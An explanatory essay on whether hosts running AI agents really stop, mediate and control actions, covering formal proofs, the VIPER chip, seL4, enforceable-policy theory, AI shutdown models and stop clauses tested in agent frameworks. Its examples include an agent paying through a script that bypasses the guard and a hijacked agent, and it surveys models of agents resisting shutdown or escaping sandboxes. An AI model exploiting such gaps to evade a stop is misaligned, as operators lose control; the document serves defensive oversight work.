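# Does the running system do what the model says? Evidence that a deployed host stops, mediates and controls access

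## What a model of a stop rule or guard describes, and what it leaves out

A host is the machine and software that run a program and carry out its actions. When the program is an AI agent, those actions can include making payments, sending e-mails and changing files. The people responsible for the host usually want to control these actions with a guard and a stop rule. A guard checks an action before it takes effect. A stop rule defines which effects must end after someone stops or pauses the agent, and how soon. Engineers can describe both in a formal model, which is precise enough for mathematical proof, and then prove, for example, that the model never permits a payment after a stop.

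A proof about a model of a stop rule or guard does not show that the host in service behaves the same way, and further work on the model alone will not show it either. An assessor has to work from finite descriptions, meaning bounded accounts of the system that somebody offers as evidence, such as a diagram, a policy file, a proof, a test record, or a hash that identifies a program. Each provides part of the evidence that the host matches the model.

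### A host that sends e-mail and makes payments

In this example, a host runs an agent that can send e-mail and make payments, and a human operator must approve each of these actions. The model is a state machine, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and a table that gives the next state and any output for each pair of state and input. In the state *running*, the agent works and no action awaits a decision. In *held*, one action awaits a decision. In *stopped*, the host should do nothing more for the agent. The agent supplies the input *request*, and the operator supplies *approve*, *reject* and *stop*.

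| State | request | approve | reject | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running | go to held | ignore | ignore | go to stopped |
| held | ignore | perform the action, go to running | discard the action, go to running | discard the action, go to stopped |
| stopped | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore |

Induction on the number of inputs after the stop proves "no payment after stop". A stop takes the machine to *stopped* from every state, and no cell in the bottom row leads out of that state, so the machine stays there. The only cell with an action is in the *held* row, so no later input can produce a payment.

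Now take three hosts whose source code follows this table cell by cell.

On one host, the agent also has a tool for running scripts, and the scripts can read a configuration file that contains the key to the payment service. When the operator presses stop, the guard enters *stopped* and ignores every request, as it should. But the agent still pays an invoice, using a script that never contacts the guard.

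Another host still runs last month's version of its program, in which an approval that arrives after a stop releases the held payment. A programmer has corrected the source code, but nobody has restarted the service, so a reviewer who reads the repository will not see the error in the running program.

On the remaining host, the main program hands each approved payment to a worker, a separate process that contacts the payment service and retries every minute if the service does not answer. The stop ends the agent and the main program but leaves the worker running, so the worker still makes the payment when the service recovers. In the table, approval and payment are one step, so the model has no state for "approved but not yet paid". On the real host, the commit point (the moment after which the host can no longer withdraw the payment by itself) comes minutes later than the diagram implies.

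An assessor who wants to rule out failures like these has four links to check:

- Model to source code. Every path through the code must correspond to something the table allows. A programmer who looks for a stop signal only in *running*, and forgets *held*, breaks this link.
- Source code to running program. The program that the processor executes today must come from the code that the reviewers read.
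- Guard to every route. Each way in which the host can cause a payment or an e-mail must pass through the guard.
- Stop signal to actual cessation. After the signal, everything that could still produce an effect must cease to do so.

### Properties, guards and what they rest on

"No payment after stop" is a safety property, a requirement that something never happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977 together with its counterpart, the liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens. The difference matters for evidence. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one execution. If an execution violates a safety property, some finite opening part of its trace already contains the violation, and nothing later can repair it. With a liveness property, any finite trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the requirement. "Every held request eventually gets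 a decision" is of this sort: a week of silence does not refute it. A deadline changes the logic. "Every worker ends within five seconds of a stop" is a safety property, and a worker that is still alive in the sixth second refutes it. (How to word a stop claim so that a tester could refute it is a matter for the next section.)

A trace can expose a violation only if the recorder captures the event. On the host with the payment script, the guard's own log would satisfy the property even though the bank statement would show a violation.

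James Anderson's 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force set out the classic requirements for a guard, which it called a reference monitor. Every access must invoke the guard, nobody can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The payment script violates the first requirement, and the state machine could not have revealed this because its inputs do not include payments that bypass the guard. Passing an action through a check before it takes effect is called mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), made complete mediation a design principle, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. The paper also advises suspicion of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.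 The worker process relies on an approval that was valid when the operator gave it but that the stop has since withdrawn.

Access control decides which party may perform which action on which object. Mediation is separate, because a host can have a correct access policy and still leave a route on which it never checks that policy.

Even a small guard depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the evidence does not check. For the payment host, this would normally include the processor, the compiler, the operating system that keeps the agent out of the guard's memory, the store that holds the payment key, and the login system that establishes that an *approve* came from the operator. A proof about the table still depends on all of these working correctly.

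### What a correctness proof can reach

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, described the general difficulty in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He began with 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat dismissed the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The program had not failed by the standards of its designers' model, but that model left out the moon, and Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have revealed the omission.

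Smith's analysis separates the relation between a program and a model from the relation between that model and the world. Proofs deal only with the first. The engineer writes a specification of what the program should achieve, then the program, both in the terms of the same model, and proves that they agree. Smith wanted to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". His example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the engineer adds that neither factor may equal 1, the program can return −1 and −14. In both cases the program provably meets its specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the engineer intended. Smith argued that there was no theory of the relation between model and world, and that simulation could not make up for the lack of one, because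 engineers build simulators from the same models.

He remarks in passing that when people are part of a system, designers come under pressure to specify internal actions instead of outside effects. They end up proving that the computer raises the voltage on a line, when everyone needed to know whether a missile would launch only in a real attack. The same thing can happen with stop rules. The proof about the payment table shows that the guard issues no payment command after a stop, but the account's owner wanted to know that no money leaves the account.

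The philosopher James Fetzer went further, arguing in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. He accepted deductive proof for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures, because what a program causes on a physical machine is an empirical matter. The journal that had published him then printed angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of wrongly taking the purpose of verification to be an absolute guarantee. For an assessor, the important point is that this defence concedes that verification gives no such guarantee. Much later, Andrew Appel and colleagues promised that properties proved about a program would "actually hold when the program runs". The blogger egdaylight called this a category mistake of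 the kind Fetzer had described, while granting that verification has a lot to offer in practice.

The qualification is easily lost, as happened in this debate. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that the consequences of executing a program follow by deduction from its text "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted the sentence without those four words, which contained the whole assumption about the machine. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object, and Barwise replied that an ellipsis had dropped out between drafts.

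### The VIPER microprocessor

Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER chip for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. They kept it simple enough to analyse by giving it few instructions and no ordinary interrupts. They also built it to stop if it detected an internal error. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the formal proofs and then wrote an account of their limits.

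The chip's formal model largely left out stopping and restarting. Cohn (1989) explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the top-level specification covered only the cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and executes an instruction. It omitted the operator's external reset and the time-out that ends a wait for failed memory. Her analysis of the more detailed design therefore had to assume that nobody reset the machine during an instruction, that the time-out never fired, and that no error signal was present when an instruction began. Even a complete proof under those assumptions would not have ruled out a chip that resets incorrectly.

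The proofs also covered fewer levels of the design than the word "verified" suggests. VIPER's designers described it at several levels, from the top-level specification through a "major state" model and a block diagram to the logic gates. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* had already reported the finished proof, which connected the two most abstract levels. Both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof never had to evaluate it and did not show whether VIPER could add. For the block diagram, Cohn derived the effect of every instruction, in several million elementary inference steps, but for practical reasons did not complete the comparison with the top level.

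Cohn's work turned up minor errors in both of the abstract descriptions, none of which appeared in the manufactured chips. But the factory was already building the chips when the Cambridge work began, apparently from different design documents, so a flaw could just as easily have been present in the chips and absent from the model. Cohn also made a mistake when she turned the block diagram into logic. She swapped two line names, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

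The sales literature made stronger claims. One brochure offered "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and another text stated that the gate-level design had been proven to conform. Cohn was willing to read the brochure's claim as loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a physical object. She wrote that the claim about the gate-level design could be called false, because to her knowledge nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level. One of the designers had checked the gates using a simulation method.

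These labels had consequences. A defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Brock and Hunt (1990) later reviewed the work and concluded, in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, that VIPER's developers had never completed the formal verification. An MP then asked about the ministry's announcements on the chip's reliability and its dealings with Charter Technologies, which had published one of the brochures, and the minister had nothing to add (Hansard, 1991). In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) took the controversy as a sign that the parties disagreed about what "proof" means.

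Cohn proposed that anyone who calls a system verified should state which descriptions of it the proof connects, which behaviours the higher-level description leaves out, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. Those assumptions appear in the formal theorem as the "if" part of an implication, but summaries tend to omit them. For a stop rule, the first thing to check is whether the specification mentions the stop at all.

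### Proof with tested assumptions

Proof can still be good evidence. Barwise answered Fetzer that program verification is applied mathematics, like a calculation about a bridge or an orbit. Its theorems hold of the model, and of the world as far as the model fits it. He called confusing the model with the world the "Fallacy of Identification". Fetzer's critics could add that the fit is unusually good in computing. Barwise reports that three verification researchers, Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young, replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its Boolean function is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies the connection must also deny physical science.

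Even a small gap between the model and the machine can let an attacker in. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives the example of row-hammer, an attack in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Proofs about software usually assume that only a write to a cell can change it. Row-hammer makes that assumption false on the attacked machine, so the proof's conclusion no longer applies there, even though the theorem is not refuted.

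Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on its assumptions. An evaluator can skip large parts of the implementation (7,500 lines of C for the verified operating-system kernel seL4) and examine what the proof assumes instead. They compare proof with fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs. Fuzzing supports a claim that the program is free of certain faults only if the program in service never enters a state that the fuzzer did not visit, which is very unlikely for any sizeable program. The assumptions behind a proof are more likely to be true, provided somebody reads them. That takes effort. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

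For the payment host, the argument shows only that no payment leaves the account after a stop if all four links hold. The proof about the table is as certain as anything in the assessment, but money could still be lost if a link fails. Some links are also harder to model than others. Barwise thought models of computers were "in above average shape", because people built the machines and know how they work, and that models of users and surroundings were far worse. He noted that many faults in released programs come from situations that nobody anticipated. Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, went further and traced virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. On that reasoning, an assessor should worry less about how the guard's code executes and more about a forgotten key in a configuration file.

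### Formal models of AI shutdown

AI safety researchers have also built formal models of shutdown, mostly to find out whether an agent pursuing a goal would resist being shut down. They model the agent's incentives in detail but assume that the stop works.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about agents that learn from reward, which may learn to avoid or seek interruptions if people keep interrupting them. The paper defines conditions under which interruptions do not distort an agent's eventual behaviour. It shows that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, meets these conditions, while Sarsa, a close relative, needs a modification. The paper models an interruption as an operator that replaces the agent's policy with another one. The interruption takes effect with a probability the designer sets, and when it does, the replacement succeeds by definition.

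*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a robot three options. It can act, which has an uncertain value U for the human; switch itself off, which has value 0; or defer to the human, who knows U and presses the switch whenever U is negative. Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Suppose U is 4 or −2 with equal chance. Acting is then worth 1 on average and deferring is worth 2, so the robot prefers to defer.

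The game assumes that the switch works. If it works only with probability q, and the robot knows this, deferring is worth 2 − (1 − q) = 1 + q. The robot still prefers to defer for any q above zero, but the human's protection shrinks in proportion to q. At q = 0, when the switch is connected to nothing, the robot is indifferent between deferring and acting. A robot's willingness to defer is therefore very weak evidence about whether the switch works.

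Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. The system sits inside a deliberately weak inner sandbox within a strong outer one. An "extremely simple, fast, and reliable self-shutdown button" sits between the two, and any capability that would worry the designers should also be enough for the system to reach it. A system that cannot reach the button pursues its secondary goal of being useful.

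Conitzer thinks the button must actually work, since otherwise the system might go on to gather resources to make sure that its press had counted. But his informal theorem, that people following the scheme would never create a dangerously capable system, doesn't assume a working button. It rests on four assumptions: any dangerous level of capability lies above some lower level sufficient to escape the inner sandbox; developers will test a system between those two levels before building a more powerful one; that system will immediately escape and press the button; and the developers will then stop building stronger systems. All four could be true even if the button only lit a lamp. The theorem's conclusion would still follow, because it depends on how the developers respond to the press, but the system that pressed the button would still be running.

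## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

To check a supplier's claims about a host, an assessor has to turn each one into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of a single trace. Suppose the supplier tells an operator that the host "can be stopped" and that "access is controlled". No trace could show either claim to be false, because neither specifies which effects it covers, when it starts to apply, or what event would count as a failure. If a payment leaves the account two minutes after a stop, the supplier can answer that the agent did stop and the payment was already on its way.

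### Four clauses for a stop

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) states a checkable claim for the approval, cancellation and timeout features of six open-source frameworks for building agents. The vendors had never promised a formal specification, so Khan inferred one from the features' names and documentation. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, one of the six, describes pausing the whole graph of steps while it waits for outside input. The inferred specification has four clauses, which apply to gated effects, meaning those that the deployment has placed under control. An effect "lands" when it reaches its commit point.

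| Clause | Rule | A trace of the payment host violates it if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No gated effect of the run lands between a pause and the decision | a payment or e-mail commits after the host enters *held* and before the operator decides |
| Rejection | A rejected effect never lands | the operator rejects the payment of invoice 17, and that payment commits anywhere in the trace |
| Resume | Each effect lands at most once, even if the host repeats a step when it resumes | the trace contains two commits for invoice 17 |
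| Stop | After the caller observes a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run lands | the host reports the run as stopped, and a payment or e-mail from that run commits later |

The approval clause covers the whole run, not only the action awaiting a decision. If an agent requests two payments in one step, a host could hold one and let the other through. Khan found that five of the six frameworks did this with parallel actions. The payment host's state machine cannot show this failure because it ignores every request while an action is held.

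A timeline shows why all four clauses should be judged at the commit point. Suppose the operator approves a payment at 10:00:05, and the worker's first call to the payment service fails a second later. At 10:00:30 the operator presses stop and the screen shows "stopped". At 10:01:06 the worker tries again and the payment goes through. The payment violates the stop clause when judged at the commit point, but an assessor who judges by the time of the request or the approval would find no violation, since both came before the stop. Now suppose instead that the first call succeeds at 10:00:06 and the bank books the payment at 10:03. An assessor who judges by the booking time would wrongly find a violation, because the host could no longer withdraw the payment when the operator pressed stop.

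Judging too early can also make a working guard appear to fail. An agent that submits a payment during a pause has violated nothing, because a payment has to be submitted before it can be held. A worker may also keep computing after a stop, provided the result never takes effect. In Khan's tests, each tool writes a single log entry exactly at the commit point, and the violation predicate is fixed before the test runs, so every trace can be classified as a violation or not.

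The stop clause applies only once the caller observes the stop, so a host can satisfy it by withholding the acknowledgement until the payment has gone through. CrewAI, another of the frameworks, reported a timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect, which Khan recorded as a separate kind of failure. An operator who cares about delay needs an additional claim, such as that the host acknowledges every stop within two seconds.

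All four clauses are safety properties. None requires that a held action ever receive a decision, and Khan left that requirement out on purpose because it depends on the person who approves. An operator can still limit the wait with a timer that rejects the action automatically. When Khan tried this with a half-second limit, the timer rejected the waiting action, and the gate refused a valid approval that arrived afterwards.

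### Access claims

An access claim must also be stated in a form that can be checked. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) start from a brief that a security firm might give an agent testing a client's website: test all subdomains of example.com, use only the HTTP methods GET and HEAD, make at most 10,000 requests, and report only to the operator's dashboard. They turn this brief into conditions that each event must meet, given the events before it. The target must be in scope, the action must be on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, the running total must stay within budget, and any declared disclosure must go to a permitted destination. A trace violates the contract if any event in it fails one of these conditions.

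In their example, the agent requests a page at api.example.com and receives a redirect to admin.example-corp.com. The request complies, but following the redirect would not. To write the predicate, the operator must also settle questions the brief left open, such as whether a subdomain counts if it points to another company's servers.

For the payment host, the claim could be that no payment commits unless the payee's account is on the supplier list, the amount is at most €5,000, and the run's total stays within €20,000. The claim should also tie the approval to the exact payment. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an application that approves a GitHub merge after a review of one commit (a version of the code). If the branch moves before the merge, the application's tool may merge a different commit, as a controlled run confirmed. An agent could likewise obtain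 approval for €400 and then change the amount. So the predicate should compare the payee and amount at the commit point with those the operator saw.

### Which rules a guard can enforce

A tester may be able to refute a claim even if no guard could enforce it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections work this way.

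A monitor that observes only the current execution can enforce only policies that accept or reject each execution on its own. This excludes rules about information flow, because whether a value reveals a secret depends partly on what that value would have been in other executions. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so it must reject a partial execution that breaks the policy even if a later step might repair the violation, since the program may end first. Any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that every policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

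Ordinary access control is a safety property, because each forbidden partial execution ends with an attempt at an unacceptable operation. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it includes a maximum waiting time. Schneider wrote enforceable policies as automata. One policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has one state for before the first read and one for after it, and the second state has no transition for a send. "No payment after a stop" has the same structure, with the stop in place of the file read and the payment in place of the send.

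Schneider noted that the converse fails, since there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock.

Basin and colleagues compare two rules. The first forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until it has counted enough ticks. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A finite trace can violate this rule too, so it is a safety property, but the event that completes the violation is a tick. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the rule still holds, so the monitor must let the execution continue. It cannot refuse the fourth tick, which breaks the rule. They therefore narrowed the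 definition of safety to require that every violation become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, generalised the two categories of action into a lattice of levels of control, because a monitor may be able to suppress some actions, insert others and only watch the rest.

### "Halts eventually" and "halts within five seconds"

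"The host halts eventually after a stop" is a liveness property, so no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it.

The claim "every process of the run ends within five seconds of a stop" is a safety property because it sets a deadline. But as with the delivery rule, the guard cannot enforce it by refusing the worker's requests, because the claim is violated if the worker is still alive after five seconds. To meet the deadline, the host needs something that can end the worker, such as a kill command from the operating system, and the assessor needs evidence that the command takes effect in time on that machine.

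Only a late payment can violate the claim "No payment commits more than five seconds after a stop", and a guard can refuse that payment however long the worker keeps running. A stop claim is therefore easier to guarantee if it concerns effects, such as payments. A separate claim, supported by measurement, can cover when the processes end.

This works only if the guard controls the commit itself. On the host with the retrying worker, the guard controls only the hand-over of an approved payment to the worker. It can at best observe the commit, as it can a tick, so it cannot enforce the payment rule either. The rule becomes enforceable again if the programmers move the check into the worker, immediately before each request to the payment service.

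### The conditions in a guard theorem

David and colleagues proved that a guard applying the access conditions described above lets through only sequences of events that satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is a short induction. An empty sequence satisfies the contract. If the guard denies the next event, the sequence does not change. If the guard allows the event, the event has passed the check against everything before it, so the longer sequence also satisfies the contract. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. The proof does not depend on how the agent behaves, so it also covers an agent that a malicious web page has hijacked.

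The conclusion is about the sequence in the guard's own record. To extend it to what happens in the world, the paper adds a corollary that the real effects satisfy the contract if the deployed system implements the guard faithfully and passes every relevant effect through it. The paper lists the obligations this places on the deployment and says that Lean did not prove them. One is mediation coverage, which requires every relevant event to reach the guard before it happens and not to happen if the guard denies it. Another is correct event extraction, which requires the guard's description of each event to match the real effect, including any disclosures that the contract covers.

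When the agent pays an invoice with the key from the configuration file, coverage fails because the payment is missing from the guard's record. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the host. David and colleagues make this point about any tool that bypasses the guard.

Extraction can fail even when every payment goes through the guard. If the guard reads the payee's name from a description field but the bank pays the account number in the request, the guard can approve a payment to "Acme Ltd" that goes to someone else. David and colleagues describe a case from their own setting in which a guard in the operating system's kernel cannot read the HTTP method inside an encrypted connection, so it cannot distinguish a permitted GET from a forbidden POST.

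Khan, whose paper also presents a gate to repair the frameworks, responds to the objection that theorems like this show only that a guard which enforces the rules enforces the rules. Keeping the rules is not trivial when requests and decisions arrive at the same time or the gate restarts after a crash, and the attempt to verify the gate exposed real errors. In one, a rejection arrived after the gate had already released an action, and the action was left on record as both released and rejected. This is a good answer for what happens inside the gate, but it does not help establish that every effect goes through the gate, a condition Khan leaves to the deployment.

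*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into a specification. It sets out when a system may give an AI agent the authority for one exact action, such as a particular transfer. A positive decision produces a record of the conditions for release. A separate step may then issue a grant for that action, which the agent can use once. These are semantic requirements, and a tester can check them on the component alone. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded.

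The profile classifies other properties as matters of deployment, including complete mediation, faithful execution of the approved action and the absence of any other source of authority. Wu and colleagues state that a decision to allow an action does not establish that its execution depends on that decision. The 100 trials would have given the same results on a host where the agent could also pay with its own key.

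An assessor can sort the statements in a certificate by imagining a host where the agent has its own copy of the payment key. If a statement would still be true there, it describes the guard's decisions, as "The guard denies every payment above €5,000" does. "No payment above €5,000 leaves the account" would become false, so it needs evidence about the host.

### What a finite model leaves out

A model can also cover too little of the path to an effect. Santos-Grueiro's checker, EffectBound, takes a finite model of a service and checks whether a program using the service can complete its required work and still truthfully report that a revoked permission can no longer cause an unwanted effect. If the model omits something the service can do, the checker may find a strategy for the program that fails in practice. It may also prove that no strategy exists when one does, because the model omits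 a control that the service offers.

The false success occurred in Santos-Grueiro's work on Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. In his first model, the host could report a revocation as complete once every server had applied it. He then paused a request just after its permission check, and the request wrote its message after the report. The servers had applied the revocation, but the model ended before the last point at which the write could be prevented. He corrected this with a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked permission and delays the report until earlier requests have finished.

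The GitHub case shows how someone could wrongly conclude that a guarantee is impossible. The application's tool cannot tie a merge to the reviewed commit, so no program limited to that tool can both avoid a wrong merge and guarantee that the right one happens. GitHub's native interface does have a check for this, so the impossibility holds for the tool but not for GitHub.

On the payment host, the original state machine gives a false success because it leaves out the worker. A model that includes the worker but omits the operator's power to kill it could give a false impossibility, the conclusion that nothing can prevent a retry after approval. If the evidence does not justify the model in both respects, EffectBound returns the verdict "unsupported" instead of an answer. Santos-Grueiro notes that the checks can show that a model ends too early, but not that it contains every path through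 the service.

### Claims that pass because they are empty

A guard that refuses everything satisfies all four stop clauses and any access policy. This follows from Schneider's observation that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces every weaker one, and that the strictest policy permits no execution. Santos-Grueiro excludes useless guards by requiring every model to contain at least one case in which authorised work must succeed. The payment host also needs a claim of this kind, for example that an approved payment to a listed supplier commits within a minute if the payment service is working and nobody presses stop.

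A conditional claim is also true, vacuously, if its condition never occurs. A thousand traces without a stop all satisfy "no payment commits after a stop", as do a thousand in which the operator presses stop while the agent is idle. A trace tests the stop clause only if a payment is under way when the stop arrives. It tests the approval clause only if the agent attempts a second gated action during the pause. It tests the rejection clause only if something submits the rejected payment again or already has it in progress, and the resume clause only if the host resumes a run after a payment has landed.

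The resume clause can also be empty because of how the host identifies effects. The host needs a key for each effect to count how often it occurs. Khan points out that if the software creates a new key for each attempt, the at-most-once rule excludes nothing, because no two attempts count as the same effect. The supplier is paid twice, and the log shows two different payments, each made once. Counting by invoice number would reveal the duplicate.

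A proof can be empty if its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. An assessor can test for this by using the proof tool to try to prove something plainly false from the same assumptions, such as that no payment ever commits. If that proof succeeds, the original proof is no evidence about a host that does make payments.

A more general method is to break the model on purpose and repeat the check. If the claim still passes, it does not depend on the part that changed. Here are five changes to the state machine of the payment host, each made separately:

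| Cell | New entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *stopped*, request | go to *held* | Stop clause fails: a later approval pays after the stop |
| *held*, reject | perform the action, go to *running* | Rejection clause fails |
| *held*, approve | perform the action, stay in *held* | Resume clause fails: a second approval pays the same invoice again |
| *held*, stop | perform the action, go to *stopped* | Approval clause fails: the payment lands without a decision |
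| *held*, approve | discard the action, go to *running* | All four clauses pass, but no payment ever lands |

The original proof of "no payment after stop" would detect only the change in the *stopped* row. It would still hold for a machine that responds to the stop button by making the held payment, because that payment happens before the machine reports that it has stopped. The approval clause rules out this error, and only the companion claim about successful payments rules out the machine that discards everything.

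Sometimes a change has no effect for a good reason. If someone alters the approve cell in the *stopped* row to "perform the action", every clause still passes, because the stop has already discarded the held action. Khan found much the same thing when altering the gate's code to test its test suite. One of five changes made no difference when requests arrived one at a time, because a cancellation had already deleted the held actions. It mattered only when a decision and a cancellation arrived together, and a separate tool that explores such timings detected the difference. A change that passes the check therefore needs an explanation, and the explanation should still hold when two inputs arrive at once.

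## Proving that the program follows the model

The properties of the payment host's state machine hold for its program only if the program never does anything the state machine forbids. A refinement proof shows this for every possible execution, including those no tester would think to try. It connects the model to the source code, and a few projects have extended it to the compiled machine code.

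### A refinement proof for the payment host

Suppose the guard's program keeps two variables. The variable `pending` is either empty or contains one action awaiting a decision, and `stopped` is either true or false. At the start, `pending` is empty and `stopped` is false. The program responds to each input as follows:

| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| request | if `stopped` is false and `pending` is empty, put the action in `pending` |
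| approve | if `pending` contains an action, perform it and empty `pending` |
| reject | empty `pending` |
| stop | empty `pending`, then set `stopped` to true |

The proof starts with a relation that pairs each model state with the program states that represent it:

| Model state | `stopped` | `pending` |
|---|---|---|
| *running* | false | empty |
| *held* | false | one action |
| *stopped* | true | empty |

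The variables also allow a combination that represents no model state, in which `stopped` is true and `pending` still contains an action. The proof has to show that the program never waits for input while the variables hold these values.

The program starts in a state that represents *running*, the model's starting state. From each of the three related pairs of states, each of the four inputs must produce the same output in the program as in the model and leave the two in related states. This gives twelve cases, one for each cell of the original table. When *approve* arrives in *held*, both perform the action, then the program empties `pending` and the model goes to *running*, so their states still correspond. When *approve* arrives in *stopped*, the relation guarantees that `pending` is empty, so the program does nothing, as the model requires. The proof makes explicit that the code for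 *approve*, which doesn't check `stopped`, is safe only because the code for *stop* has already emptied `pending`.

If a programmer forgets to empty `pending` on a stop, the case for *stop* in *held* fails, because the program ends in the combination that matches no state in the model. The failed case shows the mistake at the stop itself, whereas a tester would notice it only by sending an approval afterwards and seeing the payment go out.

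The program and the model start in related states, and every step keeps them related. By induction, any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both, so every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. If the program could pay after a stop, the model could too, and the earlier proof about the table rules that out. By the same reasoning, any safety property of the model that concerns only inputs and outputs also holds for the program.

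The twelve cases assume that the program finishes handling one input before it begins the next. If another thread can handle a request after a stop has emptied `pending` but before it has set `stopped`, the request fills `pending` again and the program ends in the forbidden combination. To prevent this, the programmer can add a lock and prove that it works. Otherwise the proof must treat each assignment as a separate step and cover every order in which the threads' steps can occur.

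Some properties do not transfer in this way. If a program hangs after the first request, its traces are all beginnings of traces the model allows, so it passes every safety check even though it never makes a payment. Confidentiality can also fail to transfer, because it depends on comparing executions. If the model lets the host return any number as a receipt, a program that returns the secret payment key as the receipt number still produces only permitted traces. Proving that a program responds, or that it keeps a secret, takes additional work.

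### Rice's theorem

No tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether it obeys the stop rule. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

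No algorithm can always decide whether a host will make a payment after a stop. For any program P that cannot itself make payments, one can build a host that waits for a stop, runs P, and makes a payment if P finishes. This host pays after a stop exactly when P finishes. A tool that could always decide whether a host pays after a stop could also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle examine every state, but a single megabyte has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible contents.

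The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. Tools can still produce proofs for some programs, as Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. Engineers who want a proof write the program in a way that makes one feasible, specify how the program relates to the model, and let a machine check the steps. The tool often can't determine whether the program follows the model, which does not mean that the program is wrong. The engineers then change the program, the specification or the proof and try again.

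For a host that runs an AI agent, this is a reason to concentrate on proving the guard. The agent can write arbitrary scripts as it works, so any tool that checks them before they run will sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. The guard is a single program, and its developers can keep it simple enough to prove that it follows the model.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example of a program built this way is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor. A microkernel leaves as much as possible, such as file systems and device drivers, to ordinary programs outside it. On a payment host, seL4 could prevent the agent from accessing the guard's memory.

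seL4 controls access through capabilities. Each capability refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and grants certain rights to it. A process can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the owner can revoke a capability at any time, which also cancels any copies given to others. A stop on the payment host could therefore revoke the agent's capability for the channel to the payment worker. That would prevent new requests from the agent but would not recall a payment the worker is already retrying.

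A chain of proofs connects such access rules to the machine code. The top-level proofs show that the kernel's specification has three security properties. Integrity means that an application cannot modify data without authorisation, confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authorisation, and availability means that it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources. A refinement proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, so the code has these properties too.

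The last part of the chain goes from C to binary code. The original proof, reported in Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser explains that this was uncomfortable because the team used GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and because C is ambiguous enough that a compiler may give a program a different meaning from the one used in the proof. The team built tools to compare each compiled binary with the proof's meaning of the C code, rather than trying to verify GCC itself. A compiler error that changes the kernel's behaviour should then make the comparison fail. These tools include automatic solvers that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* rates below the checker for the rest of the proof.

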